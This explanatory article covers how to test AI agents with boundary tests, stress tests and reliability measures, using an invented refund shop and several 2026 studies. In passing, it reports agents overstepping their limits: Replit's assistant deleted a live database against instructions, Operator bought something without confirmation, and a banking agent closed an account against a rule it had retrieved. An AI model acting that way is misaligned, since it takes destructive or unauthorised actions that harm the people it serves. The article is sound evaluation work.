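# Testing the quality of AI agents: boundary tests, stress tests and trials with representative users

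## What an AI agent is, and what boundary and stress tests ask of it

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools and control software that let it act on a task. Unlike a plain chatbot, which can only answer, an agent can look up an order, cancel a flight or pay out money. Its mistakes therefore have consequences outside the conversation, and whoever deploys one wants to know beforehand how it will behave. Testers usually give the agent a batch of jobs and report the share it completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) objected that this figure does not distinguish an agent that always fails the same few jobs from one that fails at random equally often, and that it counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as the same kind of failure. They cite failures in real products: Replit's coding assistant deleted a live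 database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Take an invented shop that lets an agent handle refunds by chat. The shop gives it three rules:

1. The agent may refund an order within 30 days of delivery.
2. A refund above 200 dollars needs a manager's approval.
3. The agent must check the customer's identity before it does anything else.

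The agent works through tools, which are functions or outside services that it can call. It has four tools, for looking up an order, checking identity, asking a manager for approval and paying the refund. A task is one job with a starting state and a test of success. For example, a customer wants a refund for a 45-dollar kettle that arrived twelve days ago, and the task succeeds if exactly 45 dollars returns to the right card. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. The trace is the record of that run, and consists of the messages and, where the tester can see them, the tool calls. The grader decides whether the run passed, and may be a program, a language model or a person.

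*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript". The guide also separates the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. Similarly, a refund agent may end with a friendly message without having sent the money.

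### Why the whole system is the object under test

The shop is testing both the model, which picks the words and the tool calls, and the control software around it. This software, which researchers call the scaffold or harness, determines what text the model receives, whether a failed call gets a second try and when the run stops. These choices affect scores considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, under one scaffold and 55.4% under another. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as an advance in the model.

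The effect varies between sets of tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, with higher values for closer agreement. The results ranged from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web's web tasks to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The low figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, but even the upper end is far from agreement.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in a benchmark where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the model had almost nothing to get wrong. The grader checked the form of the submission without comparing the records with the true ones. Two leading models both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script without a language model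 scored 96.8. When the researchers left decisions about retries, duplicates and submission to the models and graded the records for accuracy, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1.

The original benchmark was close to useless for comparing models. A shop, however, would benefit from a scaffold that reliably retries failed requests, because customers would get their refunds whichever component was responsible. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish between comparing models under one fixed set-up and comparing complete agent systems. The shop needs to evaluate the complete system, so it should test the agent exactly as customers will meet it, and test again after any change, even to a line of the instructions. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*,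 Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn that a change to the prompts, policies, tools or safeguards can silently break a workflow on the next release.

### τ-bench, the standard customer-service benchmark

Much of the research on agents of this kind uses τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, which are its only way to read or change the database. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

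The tools enforce part of the policy. For example, they return an error if the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent must apply other rules without this check. The airline's baggage allowance varies with membership level and cabin class, and the agent must fill in how many bags the passenger pays for. Tests of an agent's limits can find the most mistakes with rules like this one, because no software blocks a wrong entry.

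A second language model plays the customer. It follows an instruction hidden from the agent and sees the conversation but not the tool calls. In one instruction, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Yao and colleagues worded the instructions so that the policy allows exactly one correct final state of the database. To catch ambiguous wording, they ran each retail task more than 40 times and rechecked the ones the agent rarely or never solved.

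The grader is a program with two checks. The final database must match the correct one, and the agent's messages must contain any facts the customer asked for (in Mei Davis's case, the figures 54.04 and 41.64). The conversation can otherwise take any course. Zhang and colleagues tested this grader on recorded runs. It passed a successful run and failed the same run after they corrupted a database entry or the answer. But the grader does not check the steps the agent took. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that breaks the policy by issuing a return without first asking the customer to confirm can still pass.

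Zhang and colleagues also switched between the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, and one model's score changed by as much as 0.267. They ran only 15 tasks, once each, so chance alone could produce a change of about that size.

The 2024 scores are out of date, but one pair shows why repeated runs matter. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run. Its pass^8, the probability that eight runs of the same task all succeed, was about 25%. Sierra released a second version in June 2025 and a third in March 2026. According to Sierra's announcement (*𝜏³-Bench*), the third version corrects faulty tasks and adds voice calls and a banking domain with 698 internal documents. At its release, text agents with reasoning scored about 85% on customer-service tasks, while the best model solved about a quarter of the banking tasks.

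### Partitions, boundaries and stress in ordinary software

Testing at the limits is much older than AI agents. Even a simple program accepts more inputs than anyone can try, so testers sort the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, a technique called equivalence partitioning. According to *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of ISTQB, an international board that certifies software testers, if one value from a group exposes a defect, any other value from that group should expose it too, so one test per group is enough.

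A form that accepts ages from 18 to 65 divides people into three groups: too young, accepted and too old. A tester who tries 10, 30 and 80 has covered all three. But if the programmer wrote "older than 18" instead of "18 or older", those three ages would still give the right result, and the form would turn away every 18-year-old.

Boundary-value analysis deals with this by testing at the edges of the groups, because programmers tend to set limits one step too high or too low, or leave them out. For the age field, the values are 17, 18, 65 and 66. Ministry of Testing's *Boundary testing*, a page from a community of software testers, uses the same example and adds 19 and 64. Whether to include the extra values depends on which mistakes the tester wants to catch. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) lists ten ways to get the comparison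 wrong when checking that a login name has at least six characters. Tests at lengths 5 and 6 expose eight of them, a test at length 4 exposes another, and a test at length 7 exposes the last.

The method works only if the values have an order, because otherwise there is no boundary to test. It also handles one quantity at a time, whereas a refund depends on the date, the amount and the identity check together. For such combinations, ISTQB recommends a decision table, which lists each feasible combination of conditions with the action that should follow. Finally, the tester must be able to tell which side of the limit the program put a value on. Hamburg and Roman give the example of a bank that charges 1% of a trade but at least one euro. The rule switches at 100 euros, but trades of 100.00 and 100.01 euros both cost one euro after rounding, so testing them doesn't show which rule the program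 applied. The useful amounts are 99.49 and 100.50 euros, the nearest ones at which the wrong rule would produce a different fee.

Stress testing was originally about load. ISTQB's separate syllabus on performance testing, *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2018), defines it as testing at or beyond the limits of the expected workload, or with less memory, bandwidth or computing capacity than normal. Load testing stays within the traffic that operators realistically expect. For agents, stress testing also covers any other condition that a tester deliberately makes harder than normal, such as a garbled request, a very long conversation or a tool that returns an error. The tester still wants to see the system degrade gracefully rather than fail abruptly, a principle of robustness that Rabanser and colleagues take from aviation and car engineering.

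### How an agent differs from an age field

The refund agent has boundaries that look familiar. Refunds are allowed up to day 30, and those above 200 dollars need a manager's approval. A tester should write cases for day 30, day 31, 200 dollars and 200.01 dollars, which would take about a minute. But unlike an agent, the age field gives the same result every time, takes a number, and keeps nothing from one visitor to the next.

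An agent's output varies between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. The final replies matched word for word in under 5% of comparisons. The order of the tool calls was much more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, and the details passed to the tools averaged 0.69. The models are now old and ran at a setting that allows random variation, but lowering that setting to zero does not make an agent repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on programming tasks, some of them at zero. Depending on the configuration, the score from a single pass through the 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the zero setting did not reduce the spread. Runs of the same task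 often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then went on to different solutions. So one correct refusal on day 31 is weak evidence that the agent will treat the next customer on day 31 correctly, and a test that compares the agent's wording with a stored answer will often fail good runs.

Partitions are less reliable for an agent because its input is language. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", an example from Rabanser and colleagues, belong in one group, but the agent may not treat them alike, so passing a test on one doesn't show that it will handle the other correctly. Sentences also have no natural order. No sentence comes next after "I'd like my money back" in the way that 31 comes after 30, so the tester has to decide which small changes ought to matter. "I ordered it" and "my husband ordered it" differ by only a word or two, but in the refund shop the second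 should change how the agent handles identity. For an agent, a boundary is therefore any place where a small change in the input or the situation should change its action, whether or not a number is involved.

An agent's state builds up as the conversation goes on. Testers have long drawn diagrams of ordinary programs' states, but no diagram covers everything that the customer and the tools have sent an agent so far. Anthropic notes that mistakes can carry over from one turn to the next and compound. Some boundaries also come well into the conversation. Lin and colleagues call these workflow boundaries, the points where the agent must check something before it goes on. They describe an airline agent that looks up a booking, establishes that the passenger may cancel it, and only then asks for confirmation. To find out whether the agent would cancel without proper confirmation, the tester must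 first bring the conversation to that point. The refund shop's identity rule is also a workflow boundary, and a customer could try to get past it in the first message or in the fifteenth.

### The question each kind of test answers

A boundary test checks whether the agent respects its limits, for example by refusing on day 31, bringing in the manager at 201 dollars, and withholding order details until it knows who is asking. A stress test measures how the agent's performance declines under strain. If the payment tool times out, for instance, the shop wants the agent to check what happened or hand the case to a person rather than pay twice.

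An agent can do well on both boundary and stress tests and still fail the shop's customers. The testers may all have written in full sentences with the order number at hand, while many customers write in a second language, from a phone, about a parcel that a neighbour accepted. Testing whether the agent works for its users requires a trial with participants who are representative of them.

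## Choosing the qualities to measure and a formula for each

If a shop asks for a "reliable" refund agent, its testers need a more precise definition before they can test it. Two customers with the same complaint should presumably get the same answer, but the shop has to decide whether the agent must also take the same steps for both. It also has to decide whether the agent is unreliable if a typing error causes it to make a mistake, or if it pays out the wrong amount once a year. For each quality it cares about, the shop has to specify what a tester would observe and how to turn the observations into a number.

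Rabanser and colleagues have done this for four qualities that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study, explains the qualities by describing a reliable coworker, who gets the same thing right today and tomorrow (consistency), copes when conditions are poor (robustness), says when they are unsure (predictability), and makes mistakes that somebody can usually fix (safety). The study splits these qualities into twelve measures, scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. In the table, "confidence" is the agent's own estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that it succeeded.

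| Quality | Measure | Formula | What the tester runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed | Every task several times, unchanged |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs | The same runs, with their tool calls |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between pairs of runs, as a share of the longer run | The same runs, with their tool calls |
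| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and so on | The same runs, successful ones only |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with faults ÷ normal success rate, at most 1 | All tasks normally, then with failing tools |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with changed data formats and tool interfaces | All tasks normally, then with the changes |
| | Wording | The same ratio, with reworded requests | All tasks normally, then reworded |
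| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence | All tasks, asking for confidence after each |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | The same |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 | The same |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | All tasks, with a grader that reads the traces |
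| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that had one | The same, with a severity for each violation |

### Consistency: running the same task again

The formula for outcome consistency comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the agent passes half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)², so a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. An early version of the paper misstated this calculation, so anyone using an old copy should check the formula.

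Suppose the shop runs ten tasks five times each, and every task succeeds in four of its five runs. Then p is 0.8 for each task, 2p − 1 is 0.6, and the score is 0.36. If instead eight tasks always succeed and two always fail, the average success rate is still 80%, but the score is 1. The shop could use this second agent and have its staff handle the two kinds of task that always fail. With the first agent, every customer's request has a one in five chance of failing.

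An agent that always fails counts as consistent, so a high consistency score doesn't by itself show that an agent is good. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a page of results from the study, reports a success rate of 20.5% on airline tasks and an outcome consistency of 0.761 for that old model. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* reports 60.3% and 0.795 for a much better model.

These two scores are less alike than they look, because the lowest possible score for outcome consistency depends on the average success rate, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. If that average is a, the score cannot fall below (2a − 1)², which is 0.81 at a success rate of 95%. The minimum is about 0.35 for Claude 3 Haiku and only 0.04 for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 could have been far more erratic but was mostly consistent.

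The number of runs also affects the score. An agent with a random 50% chance of passing a task should score 0, but it will sometimes pass four or five out of five runs by luck, so its score averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Testers should therefore compare scores only between tests with the same number of runs. The paper describes five runs of each of the 26 tasks, but the success rates on the two Princeton pages are possible with three runs and not with five.

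The measures of actions describe how the agent reached its result. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two sets of proportions differ, in this case the shares of each type of tool call. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If the refund agent checks identity, looks up the order and pays in one run, then swaps the first two steps in another, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in three steps, so the sequence scores only 0.33.

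The second of those runs also broke the shop's rule that the identity check comes first. An agent that broke this rule with every customer, by always looking up the order first, would still score 1 on both measures. Rabanser and colleagues add that varied paths can be an advantage in open-ended work, and they let testers leave these measures out.

### Robustness: comparing against a normal run

If the refund agent completes 80% of its tasks normally and 72% when tools fail, its fault robustness is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9. An agent that falls from 20% to 18% also scores 0.9. A weak agent has few successes to lose, which is how Claude 3 Haiku reached an overall robustness of 0.98. The ratio is informative only alongside the two success rates used to calculate it.

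Changes to wording and environment must keep the meaning the same, or testers can't conclude anything from a lower success rate. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each request the way a hurried person types, with abbreviations, missing words and small typing errors. To vary the environment, they renamed data fields and changed formats, such as writing a flight time of 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM.

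### Predictability: calibration and discrimination

A shop could save staff time by letting the agent settle the cases it is sure about and pass on the rest, but only if the agent's confidence is a reliable sign that it is right. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They chose self-ratings because ordinary customers of the big AI companies cannot see inside a model, and because a separate judge or a trained predictor costs extra. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objected that such ratings are poorly calibrated and depend on how the question is phrased.

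Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the cases where it says 80%. Discrimination is the ability to give successes a higher confidence than failures, and guessing gives 0.5. The two can come apart completely. Take two agents that each handle ten refunds and get eight right:

| | Confidence in the 8 correct cases | Confidence in the 2 wrong cases | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
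|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Agent B | 60% | 50% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

If the shop passes the two least confident cases to its staff, they will catch both of agent B's mistakes. Agent A's confidence doesn't show which cases to check. The shop could also learn from experience that 60% from agent B means "almost certainly right", but no adjustment can separate agent A's correct answers from its mistakes. The Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, slightly favors agent A. Since Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score to represent predictability in their overall figure, a tester who plans to route cases by confidence should measure discrimination separately. The perspective paper *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) likewise recommends measuring both properties wherever a confidence threshold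 decides whether the system acts, abstains or calls a person.

The example gives agent A half credit for each tie, which is the usual convention. Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula gives no credit for ties, so agent A would get 0. An agent that keeps giving the same few round numbers will produce many ties, so testers should state which version they used.

### Safety: how often and how badly

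Compliance counts broken rules even when they cause no harm. If the refund agent skips the identity check, the run fails on compliance even if the caller is the real account holder, because a thief could exploit the same omission. In the study, GPT-4o checked each trace for violations such as wrong amounts, unrequested changes, missing identity checks and exceptions granted to customers who pleaded or threatened.

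The harm measure counts only tasks with a violation and uses the most severe violation in each. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, a formula that Pan and colleagues also use. Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation in 8 of 100 chats, and another commits a high-severity violation in 2 of 100. The risk is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02 for the first agent and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for the second, although few shops would consider the two equivalent. Pan and colleagues warn that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and an average summarizes such a pattern poorly. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall score for the same reason.

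The severity weights need checking before anyone copies them. The judge scored each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions placed exposed personal data at 6 to 8, a range labeled "high". But the researchers counted scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. A leak of a customer's data would therefore usually get a weight of 0.5, half the weight of an error counted as high.

### What 15 models scored

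Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark was τ-bench's airline domain, from which they kept only the 26 of 50 tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. They ran each task five times, used five rewordings of each, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. They set the temperature, which controls random variation, to zero where a model allowed it.

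Success rates rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low for all models, which often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They repeated the same types of action more reliably than the same order of actions. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the larger models having more ways to solve a task. Success rates may explain part of this, because they set the lowest consistency score an agent can get. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with a success rate of 20.0% has an outcome consistency of 0.72 and one with 71.5% has 0.70. The lowest possible scores for these agents were 0.36 and 0.18 respectively.

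Tool faults and changed formats had little effect, and most models scored close to 1. But the software that injected the faults also retried failed calls, so agents encountered faults in far fewer than one in five calls. Tool failures had larger effects in studies with other designs. Scores varied much more between models when tasks were reworded. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. An airline request leads to a narrow set of valid tool calls however the customer phrases it, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can lead the agent to a completely different search. The refund agent is more like the airline case, so rewording will probably affect it less.

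Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but remained poor, and it stagnated or got worse on GAIA. All the agents were overconfident on τ-bench, and for most of them, setting aside low-confidence cases raised the success rate no more than setting aside cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. GPT-5.2 had a discrimination of 0.567, close to guessing. These figures depend on the grader, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

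Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, and Princeton University's *Key Findings* describes rare but severe errors of this kind as a possible barrier to deployment. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but that description does not fit the results on the pages for the two models above well. The average severity weight of a violation was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.63 for GPT-5.2, both above medium. The GPT-5.2 figure is based on only about 5% of its tasks.

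Rabanser and colleagues list the main limits of their study. They used two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, had a language model judge safety, and ran the agents at a temperature of zero, which may make them look steadier than they would be in service. Other researchers might also reasonably choose other measures. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed the weaknesses behind real failures, such as Replit's assistant deleting a database. But they matched measures to failures in hindsight and did not test those products, so nobody yet knows how well a good score predicts fewer incidents.

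A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough, because a perfect agent is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that autonomous work with high stakes would need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that current agents are heading there. They admit that a linear continuation of the trend would bring full reliability within three years, but they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the one from 90% to 99%. The objection is stronger than they allow for outcome consistency, which cannot fall below 0.96 at 99% success. It is much weaker for safety, because an agent that handles 99 of 100 refunds correctly may still send 5,000 dollars to a stranger in the remaining one.

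### Other lists of qualities

Pan and colleagues keep the same four qualities and add two for systems that act on the outside world or retain memories. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Its measures include the average time to detect a failure and to recover from it, and the share of rollbacks that succeed. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time, for instance by tracing where a stored fact came from and deleting it when the law requires. They offer questions but no formula for governability.

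They also count some outcomes differently. They consider an agent to have behaved reliably if it notices a gap in its information and hands the case to a person, whereas a grader that compares the final database with the correct one would usually mark that run as a failure. They also count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, although they concede that the reasoning an agent writes down may not be what produced the answer.

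The two groups differ on how much of classical reliability engineering applies to agents. That field defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this does not yet transfer to agents, because nobody can list the requests an agent will receive or agree on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues accept a reliability claim on the condition that it specifies what counts as a failure, who will use the system and for what, and what evidence supports the figure. The first view seems right for a general assistant. A refund agent has only three rules and four tools, and the shop that runs it has years of old complaints to draw on, so the shop can specify most of this and aim for a simple measure such as wrong payments per thousand chats.

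The international standard, ISO/IEC 25059, is much broader. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published the first edition in June 2023, and it is still in force. Voting on the European version of the draft replacement, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (CEN, 2025), closed in March 2026. CEN, the European standards committee, lists July 2027 as the publication date.

The standard extends a general model of software quality. For AI systems, ISO (2024) adds robustness, transparency, the ability to adapt to new data, and the ability of users and operators to step in. It also covers social and ethical risks in use. The draft adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for AI services. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page on software quality, also notes a changed definition, with the standard's warning that AI systems do not usually give correct results in all observed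 circumstances.

The ISO model works as a checklist for finding gaps in a list of requirements. It defines qualities, but often in terms that can't be tested. The draft defines robustness as the degree to which a system stays correct "under any circumstances", but a tester can only try particular disturbances and report the ratio for each. A working group is revising ISO/IEC 25058, the companion document for measures and guidance.

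### Measures for the refund agent

The twelve reliability measures leave out several qualities on the ISO checklist that matter to a shop. The resource measure covers only how much the cost varies, so an agent that spends ten dollars on every chat scores a perfect 1. None of the twelve measures usefulness or the customer's experience. For example, an agent may refund exactly 45 dollars but take twenty tiresome messages to do it, or refund a customer who would have preferred a new kettle.

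Fairness is also missing, and outcome consistency can hide unfairness. If the two tasks that always fail are the ones where customers write in a second language, the score is still 1. Rabanser and colleagues intentionally leave out fairness, privacy, deliberate attacks and the availability of the service. The shop cannot leave out attacks, because an agent that gives out money will attract fraud.

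No one reviews the refund agent's payments before they go through. Rabanser and colleagues ask more of such agents than of assistants whose work a person approves, and they advise companies to build tests around their own circumstances. A sensible set for this shop would be:

1. Correct outcomes: the share of runs in which the right amount, or nothing, goes to the right card. A handover to staff counts as correct if a rule requires it or a tool has failed. Testers count other handovers separately.
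2. Outcome consistency, with the success rate of every task beside it, so that tasks that always fail stay visible.
3. Compliance with each of the three rules, as separate figures. A run of skipped identity checks should not disappear behind perfect respect for the 30-day limit. These tests should include customers who lie.
4. Harm in dollars wrongly paid, with the largest single error as well as the total. Money is a better unit here than a severity weight. Disclosures of personal data need their own count.
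5. Robustness to rewording and to faults in the payment tool, with the success rates before and after.
6. Recovery: the share of wrong payments that the shop notices, and the time until it has put them right.
7. Differences in correct outcomes between groups of customers, such as fluent and less fluent writers.
8. Cost per settled case, the customer's time, and whether the customer considers the matter settled.

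The order of the agent's actions matters to this shop only at the identity check, which the compliance figure already covers. If the shop plans to route cases by confidence, it should measure calibration and discrimination before building anything on that plan, because GPT-5.2 came close to guessing.

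## Writing boundary tests from the agent's written rules

An agent can find the right rule and still break it. In one test by Lin and colleagues, a banking agent closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was on its way, although its search had returned the rule that forbids this. The refund shop therefore has to test every rule, however clearly it is written. The shop can do most of this work on paper, before anyone starts the agent.

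### Turning each rule into a condition

The tester begins by listing the rules. In *AdaT²*, a later study by the same group, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for rules in the agent's instructions, the code of its tools and the documents it consults. The refund shop wrote its three rules into the instructions, but the payment tool may contain a fourth, for example by returning an error when a refund is larger than the price paid.

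Each rule then has to become a condition that is either true or false for a given request, and even simple rules have gaps. "Within 30 days of delivery" leaves open whether the day of delivery counts and which time zone determines when a day ends. "Above 200 dollars" may or may not include the shipping fee. The identity rule leaves out what counts as proof. Suppose the shop decides that delivery day is day 0, that days end at midnight in the shop's own time zone, that the amount includes shipping, and that customers confirm their identity by giving both the email address and the postcode on the account.

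Lin and colleagues define a boundary as a division of users' requests into two sides that the agent must handle differently. Two identical requests can lie on different sides, because the condition may depend on what has already happened. In their example, a bank allows one increase of a card's cash limit in 24 hours, so the agent should grant a request in the morning and refuse the same request that afternoon. Similarly, a customer of the refund shop might ask for 150 dollars back an hour after receiving 150 dollars for another item in the same order. If the 200-dollar limit applies to each payment separately, any customer can collect 300 dollars this way without a manager. The shop has to decide whether to allow this before the tester can write the test.

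### Placing tests on each side

Requests that deserve the same treatment form a group, and the tests go where one group ends and the next begins. For the three rules, that gives nine tests:

| What varies | Tests and required actions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Days since delivery | 29: pay. 30: pay. 31: refuse. | 45 dollars, identity confirmed |
| Amount in dollars | 199.99: pay. 200.00: pay. 200.01: ask the manager before paying. | Day 12, identity confirmed |
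| Identity | Confirmed: pay. Half confirmed (email address only): ask for the postcode. Refused: disclose nothing and pay nothing. | 45 dollars, day 12 |

Only one thing changes within each row, so if the agent pays on day 30 and refuses on day 31, the date must be the reason. The day 29 test helps diagnose a failure on day 30. If the agent succeeds on day 29, it has a problem with the limit, but if it fails on both days, it probably has a problem with the whole task.

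Tests on the far side of a boundary are easy to neglect. If the tests stop at day 30, an agent that pays everyone passes them all. Lin and colleagues automatically generated tests for agents in four domains. In each domain, fewer than a quarter of the written boundaries the tests reached were tested on both sides.

The grader needs to apply the same limit as the written rule. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a scheduling task from WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work. The task allows at most one hour between consecutive requests, but the program that checked the result allowed 24 hours and accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap. In another benchmark, the scorer deleted the decimal point from an answer of $259,487.13, read it as almost $26 million and rejected it. The refund shop can catch such mistakes by testing its grader on a few invented results before testing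 the agent. For example, the grader should pass a run that pays $200.00 without involving a manager and fail one that pays $200.01.

Some testing tools report how many boundaries a set of tests has reached. *AgentAssay* (2026) treats the smallest and largest values that each input of a tool can have as boundaries, and calculates the fraction of them that the agent came close to. This helps find untested zeros, negative amounts and empty lists. But the 200-dollar limit lies between the smallest and largest amounts that the payment tool accepts, so the shop could reach full coverage by this measure without testing the limit.

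### Combining conditions

Real customers bring a date, an amount and an identity all at once. Three values of each make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Pairwise selection reduces this number by requiring only that each value of one condition meets each value of every other condition at least once. There are three pairs of conditions with nine pairs of values each, or 27 pairs in total. One test covers three of them, so at least nine tests are necessary, and nine are enough:

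| Day | Amount | Identity | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 199.99 | Confirmed | Pay |
| 29 | 200.00 | Half confirmed | Ask for the postcode |
| 29 | 200.01 | Refused | Stop |
| 30 | 199.99 | Half confirmed | Ask for the postcode |
| 30 | 200.00 | Refused | Stop |
| 30 | 200.01 | Confirmed | Ask the manager |
| 31 | 199.99 | Refused | Stop |
| 31 | 200.00 | Confirmed | Refuse |
| 31 | 200.01 | Half confirmed | Ask for the postcode |

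The saving grows quickly as conditions are added. A fourth condition with three values, such as the customer's tone, brings the number of combinations to 81, but nine tests can still cover every pair of values.

For this agent, however, the selection has a serious gap. An agent that wrongly sends 200-dollar refunds to the manager would pass all nine tests. In six of them, the agent must stop at the identity check, so the date and the amount never matter. Three tests use exactly 200 dollars, but in two of those the agent must stop at the identity check, and in the third the request comes a day too late.

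When one condition can hide the others like this, it is better to test it separately. The shop can test all nine combinations of date and amount with a confirmed identity, then add two tests in which identity is the only reason to deny the refund, one with a half-confirmed identity and one with a refusal. These eleven tests catch the mistake at 200 dollars. Pairwise selection remains useful for conditions that shouldn't change the outcome, such as tone, spelling and the type of product.

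Some limits depend on a sum or another relation between values. *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* (Guo, Li and Tsuchiya, 2025) gives the example a + b ≤ 5, where the boundary for a depends on the value chosen for b. Similarly, if a customer returns two items priced at 120.00 and 80.01 dollars, each price is within the refund agent's limit, but the total of 200.01 dollars exceeds it.

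When an exception to a rule has its own exception, each level needs a test. Suppose the shop accepts late returns of faulty goods, unless the customer caused the fault. On day 40, the agent should refuse to refund a working kettle, refund a faulty one, and refuse to refund one that is faulty because the customer dropped it. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules with this structure in *Confidently Wrong*. Claude Opus 4.6, since replaced by Anthropic, got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented set of rules for certifying spacecraft. When the researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, all 70 answers were wrong, so the failures weren't due to chance.

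In all seven cases the model had turned down an applicant who qualified. A revised prompt reduced these wrongful rejections to four but raised wrongful approvals from zero to 20. If the researchers had rerun only the failed cases, the revision would have looked like an improvement. The three researchers work for Aethis, whose rule engine competes with language models, so they had an interest in finding such failures. They also report that most of the failures had disappeared a month later, although the model's name was the same and no change had been announced. The shop should therefore rerun its boundary tests regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself.

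### Boundaries that are not numbers

The limits of the agent's job also need boundary tests. The refund agent should handle "I want my money back for the kettle" and hand over "I want to sue you over the kettle". Less obvious cases fall between these, such as a customer who would accept an exchange, or one whose parcel never arrived, so there is no delivery date to count from. For each such case, the tester writes down whether the agent should act, ask a question or hand over, and pairs it with the most similar case on the other side of the boundary.

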